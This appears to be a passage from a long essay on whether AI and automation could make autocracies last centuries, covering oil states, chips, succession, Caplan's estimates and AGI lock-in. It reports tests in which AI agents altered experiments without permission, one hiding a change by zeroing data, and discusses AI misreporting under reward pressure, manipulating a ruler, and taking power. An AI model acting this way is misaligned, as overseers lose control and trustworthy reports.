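Most workers would also lose the power to hurt the regime by striking. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and cut off much of the Shah's income, which did more damage than a march of the same size could have. If a government's income came from data centres, only the people who kept them running could do this.

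The effect on a regime's lifetime would depend on whether jobs or the security forces were automated first. If factories and offices came first, a ruler would face millions of unemployed people while still relying on soldiers who had grown up with them. If the security forces came first, he would have machines to contain unrest when people lost their jobs. Drago and Laine mostly describe the end point, where the ruler needs neither workers nor soldiers, but many regimes might fall before reaching it.

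### What oil states show

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, since their governments have long raised money without taxing workers much. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each country with itself over time and found that rising oil income helped autocratic regimes survive. It made them less likely to lose power to another autocratic group, but there was no clear sign that it prevented democracy. Oil income also raised military spending, which they suggest deterred coups.

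In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and concluded that oil and minerals do not generally make countries less democratic in the long run. The two studies may be compatible, because oil could help a dictator avoid being replaced by another dictator without changing how often countries become democracies.

Rulers can stay in power whether or not they share their country's wealth. Drago and Laine draw on a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. Both rulers held power throughout the period of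 the comparison.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat each ruler faced. Oman's sultan built a welfare state because he had reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the fear of revolt would protect people in an automated state, since better surveillance and drones would make revolts less threatening, and a ruler could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed. Norway did share its oil wealth, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found the oil.

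Income that does not depend on workers seems to help an autocracy last, but largely because it pays for soldiers. A ruler with an automated army would spend the money on machines instead, and we can't tell from the record of oil states whether that would buy the same protection.

AI income may also differ from oil income. Oil is valuable partly because few places have it, while Chinese companies already release capable AI models that anyone can use. If many countries could offer the same AI services, competition would push down prices and profits. A state might then save a lot of money by using AI but earn little by selling it. Most of the profits would also reach companies first, and a ruler who depended on taxes from two or three of them would have to keep their owners content.

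### Chips, power and repairs

An automated regime would still depend on things that people make and repair. Its most vulnerable supply would probably be advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Amodei calls chips and chip-making equipment the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing the best chips in quantity. Most other autocracies could not make advanced chips at all and would depend on a foreign supplier, much as East Germany's rulers depended on Soviet troops.

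Losing that supplier would weaken a regime slowly. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it could buy no more, half would still be working after about six and a half years:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years.

Better software could get more out of the chips a regime still had, and smugglers could replace some of those it lost. An embargo might therefore stop the regime from keeping up with its rivals long before it affected the regime's control at home.

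Electricity and repairs depend on people closer to hand, who mend power lines, replace batteries and clear jammed rotors. Robots are still poor at most of this work. Technicians could strike, as Iran's oil workers did, but a ruler would need far fewer of them than he would have needed soldiers, so he could pay them very well. They would also be less inclined to refuse, because their work would not require them to shoot anyone.

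Unlike human soldiers, an automated army can be hacked. Amodei suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system in the world. He is warning about surveillance, but the regime's own drones would be vulnerable too. A foreign state with better AI might switch off an automated army or give it orders.

### Does the elite problem move to the engineers?

Rulers have always had to worry about generals, ministers and party bosses. Automation would take away much of a general's power, since he could no longer order his men to stay in their barracks. Some of that power would pass to the people who maintain the software, decide which orders the machines accept, and hold the passwords.

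There would be fewer such people, but each would be more dangerous. A general who turns against the ruler usually fails unless others join him, while an engineer with full access might need no help. If ten people had such access, and each had a 1 per cent chance of using it against the ruler in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

That is more than twice the average collapse risk of autocracies since 2001. With three people it would be about 3 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and some of these attempts would fail, but the calculation shows why a ruler would want the group to be as small as possible.

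The ruler could also require several engineers to approve every change. One traitor could then do little, but a few engineers together could block the ruler's own orders, and he built the system to avoid such refusals. If he kept a master key that overrode them all, anyone who stole it would control the army. Banks and nuclear forces face a similar trade-off, but they have outside authorities to settle disputes, and a dictator has none.

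A ruler might pick loyal people who know little about computers, such as his sons, and let AI do the technical work. That would remove most of the engineers. It would also leave nobody in his circle who could tell whether the AI was doing what he wanted.

### A ruler who depends on his machines

Yuval Noah Harari, who argued in 2018 that AI might favour dictatorships, stresses this danger in *Nexus* (2024). He imagines a ruler whose security system wakes him in the night with a warning that his defence minister is about to kill him and a request for permission to strike first. The ruler may kill his most loyal supporter on a false report if he agrees, or be dead by morning if he doesn't. Once he relies on the system for all his information, whoever or whatever controls it also controls him. Harari compares him to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander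 of his guard, in control of the information that reached him. Harari thinks an AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one person.

Even a system with no aims of its own could mislead the ruler with false accusations, because plotters, like protest organisers, are rare. If one minister in 100 were plotting, a system that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag as many loyal ministers as plotters. A ruler could check accusations with a second system, but two programs trained on the same intercepted calls would often make the same mistake. Tiberius was eventually able to have Sejanus executed because he still had other people to send letters to and other officers to command the guard.

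Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to a similar end, without a rebellion or a plot. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and those that hold back fall behind. Eventually people can no longer follow or correct what the systems do. On this account a dictator would lose influence along with everyone else, even if he formally remained in charge. If AI systems really made the decisions, the group that once held power would have lost it, and the regime would have ended even if nobody announced it.

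*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption matters for durability because a country that stopped educating its people and cut their incomes might run short of the researchers and customers it needed to keep improving AI, at least until AI could replace them too.

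Today's AI systems sometimes go beyond what people have authorised. In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) acted outside the limits their operators had set. In tests published by Anthropic, some models working as assistants in an AI laboratory altered, without permission, experiments they objected to. Most disclosed what they had done, but one replaced part of an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when asked directly.

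These reports count against the idea that machines always obey. A commander knows when a soldier refuses an order, but a ruler might not discover for months that his system had ignored one. But Anthropic designed its tests to find such behaviour, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Breaking the rules of an experiment is also very different from protecting demonstrators. A regime would try to train its models to accept any order, and developers less concerned with safety than Anthropic might not object to such models.

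False reporting is a more ordinary failure that could do as much damage. If a government rewards a system for keeping the number of reported protests low, the system may learn to leave protests out of its reports. Soviet managers and Chinese mayors also misreported figures when they were rewarded for good ones. A ruler who replaced such officials with software to get accurate numbers would have the same problem, and the software's figures would be harder to question.

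### What machines do now

Office work is the most automated of the three. Software can already check forms and stop payments, and governments can use it to punish people without sending an officer, as with Iran's car confiscations and Venezuela's benefit card. These measures work only on people who own a car or need the subsidy, and someone still has to take the car if its owner ignores the order. Police use machines to find people, but officers still make the arrests, even in China.

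Armies have automated some kinds of shooting for decades. The American Phalanx gun on warships has been able to track and fire at incoming missiles by itself since 1980, because no sailor could react in time. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target that a pilot has chosen, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines and planned the assault. Israeli analysts still approved the targets that Lavender proposed, even if their reviews were brief. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare was not yet fully autonomous.

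All of these weapons destroy things or kill people. No machine can yet search a flat, bring in a suspect unharmed, guard a prison or push a crowd back down a street without firing on it. A regime that dismissed its police today could only fine people, block their accounts or use lethal force, and it would need human officers again to make an arrest.

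## Could a regime last a thousand years or more?

A ruler whose machines could also make arrests, guard prisons and repair one another would need very few people. Some writers think such a regime could last thousands or even millions of years. Nobody can check this against a real case, since even Oman's monarchy, an extreme exception in the postwar list, dates only from 1741.

### What a thousand years would take

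Suppose that a regime faces the same collapse risk, *h*, every year. It has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if

(1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5, so *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/1000) ≈ 0.07 per cent.

That is roughly fifty times lower than the 3.7 per cent average since 2001.

| Annual collapse risk | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (autocracies, 2001–2017) | 18 years | 1 in 24 quadrillion |
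| 2% (postwar monarchies) | 34 years | 1 in 600 million |
| 0.37% | 187 years | 2.5% |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |

Removing one cause of collapse would not be enough for a regime to last a thousand years. Without protest, which caused about 23 per cent of recent regime falls, a regime would still face a risk of collapse of about 2.8 per cent a year, and its median lifetime would rise only from 18 years to 24. A median lifetime of about a thousand years requires an annual risk of 0.07 per cent. To reach that, a regime would have to remove about 98 per cent of the risk, so coups, lost elections, invasions and quarrels among insiders would all have to become extremely rare at the same time.

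But some regimes could be far more durable than the average. Suppose that one new regime in 1,000 had an annual risk of ending of only 0.01 per cent. A new regime picked at random would then have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of lasting a millennium, almost entirely because it might be one of these durable regimes. The 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues list would probably include none of them. Past lifetimes therefore can't settle whether someone could build one. That depends on why regimes end and whether technology could remove the causes.

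### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan considered this question for totalitarian regimes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. These regimes try to turn people into willing servants of their rulers. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power.

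Caplan points out, in extracts he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident that future dictators could learn to avoid.

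Apart from defeat in war, Caplan blames succession for the fall of totalitarian regimes. In a later Econlib post, he argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, while an established regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. He thinks the Soviet regime fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was only half-hearted about communism. He writes that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and would still be in power (Econlib, 2010).

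Nobody can test that claim, and the Soviet record only partly supports it. The party held power under milder leaders for 38 years after Stalin's death, so mildness alone did not bring it down quickly. Economic strain and Gorbachev's reforms also contributed to the collapse.

Contact with other countries makes the succession problem worse. Future leaders who study abroad or read foreign newspapers can see that people elsewhere live better, and may stop believing in their own system. A regime could shut them off from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

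Two developments would therefore be especially dangerous. One is any technology that solves the problem of succession, for instance by keeping a dictator alive or helping him choose an heir who will not soften. The other is movement towards a world government, because such a government would have no rival to fall behind and its citizens would have no freer country to compare it with.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours quotes this estimate and those he gave for particular circumstances.

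| What happens over the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are his own judgement, and he wrote that the question inherently involves guesswork. A totalitarian world government requires a single world state, so nearly all of his 5 per cent estimate must come from the last row. That implies roughly a 20 per cent chance that the world will unite under one government (0.05 ÷ 0.25). Someone who thinks unification is much less likely should lower the 5 per cent in proportion.

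Caplan also worries that people will unite the world to prevent other disasters, and so create a worse one. But he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over this, and that readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously.

### What happens when a dictator dies

Caplan's claim about succession seems to conflict with data on dictators who died in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime stayed intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when leaders left office in any other way, including coups and civil wars. A version of their findings published by Madan, which counts 79 deaths up to 2014, gives a survival rate of 92 per cent.

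Part of the contrast is unsurprising because coups, unlike natural deaths, are often attempts to end the regime. But deaths in office also provoke little trouble afterwards. Good Authority reports that coups took place in 6 per cent of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32 per cent after other exits. Mass protests were also much less likely, and the pattern held over five years.

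Personalist regimes are the most fragile type when a leader dies. Even so, a researcher interviewed by Meduza (2023) said that about 80 per cent of them survive the leader's death, because the elite has a strong incentive to keep things as they are. Guinea was an exception. When President Sékou Touré died in 1984, the army seized power before the party could settle the succession, and immediately disbanded the party.

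Frantz and Kendall-Taylor ask whether the same group still holds power after a leader dies, while Caplan asks whether the new leader rules as harshly as the old one. By their measure the Chinese regime survived Mao's death, but Caplan would count it as a case where totalitarianism failed to last. The Soviet regime also passes a one-year test, because the party was still in power under Gorbachev a year after Konstantin Chernenko died in office in March 1985. It lost power in 1991.

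A danger that is small at each death can also become very large over a thousand years. Suppose that rulers stay for 20 years on average, which is generous, since the average postwar autocrat lasted about seven. A millennium then contains 50 successions. If the regime survives each one with a probability of 87 per cent, its chance of surviving all of them is

0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent.

If a regime has a 92 per cent chance of surviving each succession, its chance of surviving 50 is about 1.5 per cent. For an even chance, it would need a 98.6 per cent chance of surviving each one. This calculation slightly underestimates the regime's chances, because some of the regimes that fell after a leader's death would have fallen that year anyway. Planned handovers may also be safer than sudden deaths. Mexico's ruling party changed its president every six years for more than half a century without losing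 power. But the data do not support the idea that an ordinary autocracy could survive 50 successions.

### Removing the heir

A ruler could avoid the problem by living indefinitely. *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes several rulers' attempts to do this, which 80,000 Hours summarises. Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs, some of which probably contained lead, and Kazakhstan's president Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions in public money on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

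*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power in some other way before they die of old age.

Finnveden and colleagues propose a more thorough solution, in which a ruler hands his goals to machines and so needs no heir. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are describing what would be feasible rather than what is likely, and the goal could be a good one, such as protecting democracy.

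The institution first has to record its goal. A written constitution leaves too much open, just as the Bible gives no answer to dilemmas that later technology created. Founders could instead spend a long time explaining their wishes to an AI system and working through difficult cases with it. The institution could then store the system and consult it as a judge. This assumes that the system can learn the goal well enough to apply it to situations the founders never imagined.

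The stored judge must not change by accident, so the institution keeps many copies and compares them. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given place before the next check. The majority is wrong there only if more than half the copies have the error.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 11 | about 4 in 10 billion |

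After each check, the institution replaces the faulty copies with correct ones. The arithmetic assumes that errors in different copies are independent. An earthquake could damage every copy in a data centre, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies across the Earth.

AI systems then have to carry out the goal, which would remove the need for obedient people. This assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goal its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version, because it would need only human-level systems and would have no competitors to hurry it. It could spend years testing its systems in simulated emergencies and examining their internal workings.

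A system that works in the world also has to learn, which may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting the working systems to a state the institution has already tested. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If an argument kept destabilizing the systems, the institution could avoid exposing them to it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

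Finally, the institution needs uncontested military and economic power over the world. It could then watch every person if it had to. In 2022, renting computer chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two more decades at those rates would bring the yearly cost per person to between $1 and $2,400, though chip makers are approaching physical limits and may not sustain that pace.

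Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch people this closely. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for space. Natural disasters would be a minor danger. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk that a natural disaster wipes out humanity or permanently ends civilisation. That is about one in a million a year, some 700 times lower than the annual risk that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

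They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure that the AI systems would keep their goals. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because one that accepted complete stagnation would face few new situations. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

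The order a regime founded might last a thousand years even if the regime did not. The regime would end once machines held power instead of people, though the people living under the machines might notice little difference.

### Objections and replies

Rivalry between states is the most serious obstacle. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and Caplan's probability drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall. A regime with rivals also can't stop change, which would be the surest way to keep its goals from changing. Japan almost gave up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

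80,000 Hours replies that a country far ahead in AI might force the others to submit with threats alone. Rivals might also unite by agreement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states that do not trust one another could jointly design an AI system and arm it to enforce a compromise. 80,000 Hours also describes a dictatorship that does not rule the world but uses AI to hold one large country indefinitely. To last a thousand years, though, that government would have to avoid defeat by every foreign power it faced in that time.

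The AI systems' goals could be wrong from the start. Comparing copies prevents accidental changes, but it would also preserve a badly specified goal. Majority votes have the same limit, since copies of one system tend to make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore use checkers that had not seen the information that might have misled the others. This could help, but somebody would still need to know what a correct answer looks like. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about hacking, because an attack that causes local trouble in a divided world might spread everywhere in a centralised one.

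Finnveden and colleagues think that if the AI systems did abandon the founder's goals, the systems would probably rule for purposes of their own, and people would not regain power. The dictator's regime would end, but everyone else would still be in danger.

Rulers may not want a permanent regime once they understand that they might have to give up the power to change it. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. AI might have let him bind his successors. But a ruler who builds a system that no successor can change may be unable to change it himself, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody might want such a system. If he keeps a way to change it,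 his heirs inherit it, and one of them may start reforms that help end the regime, as Gorbachev did.

Their best reply is that a ruler doesn't have to choose permanence in one step. He could first secure enough stability for a few decades, to be safe in his own lifetime, and then extend it to centuries as the technology improved and his views hardened. Each step would look like ordinary caution. This gradual path seems more plausible than a single decision to fix the future forever, but it gives opponents inside the regime more time to act.

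Unforeseen shocks could also end a regime. Suppose a regime had removed every known threat, but something its planners had overlooked brought down regimes like it once every 500 years on average. The regime's annual risk of collapse would be 0.2 per cent, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 13.5 per cent. Planners who believed they had built a permanent order would probably be wrong.

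Finnveden and colleagues would answer that spare copies of everything important let an institution recover from surprises, and that it could learn from each mistake. Spare copies protect against damage in one place, but they work less well against an idea or a flaw that affects every copy. Freezing science would reduce the number of surprises but leave the institution with fewer ways to deal with those from outside. Freezing philosophy alone may not be possible, since new technologies raise questions about how to use them.

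### How likely is it?

Few people have published a probability. Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, estimated the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself
- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries
- a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds

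The product is about 0.3 per cent. Clare stresses that he is very uncertain about all three numbers, and the product is sensitive to them. Doubling all three raises it to 2.5 per cent, and halving all three lowers it to 0.04 per cent.

The second guess looks too low. There are about 90 autocracies today, and some past rulers have wanted to live forever or to found thousand-year empires. If the tools existed for decades, it would be surprising if nobody tried to use them. Raising that guess to 75 per cent would triple the total to about 0.9 per cent.

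The last guess, 5 per cent, is the hardest to judge because it has to account for everything that could stop an attempt, including rival states, engineers who refuse, and software that does not work as intended. If each of ten obstacles stopped 20 per cent of attempts, about 11 per cent would get through, but if each stopped 40 per cent, only 0.6 per cent would. Neither assumption is obviously wrong. Splitting the problem into more steps would not help much, because people tend to give each step a moderate probability, and multiplying enough moderate probabilities always gives a tiny one.

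The two published estimates are closer than they look. Caplan's 5 per cent covers regimes that emerge at any time in the next thousand years. If Clare's 0.3 per cent applied to each of the next ten centuries, the total would be about 3 per cent. The agreement is only weak evidence for either figure, because Clare's 80,000 Hours profile cites Caplan, so the estimates are not independent. Clare's figure also covers indefinite rule over a single large country, which Caplan's leaves out.

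Some of the people who take the idea most seriously admit that the evidence is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, called his main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. The available figures show that the probability is not obviously zero, but they are too rough to show whether it is closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.
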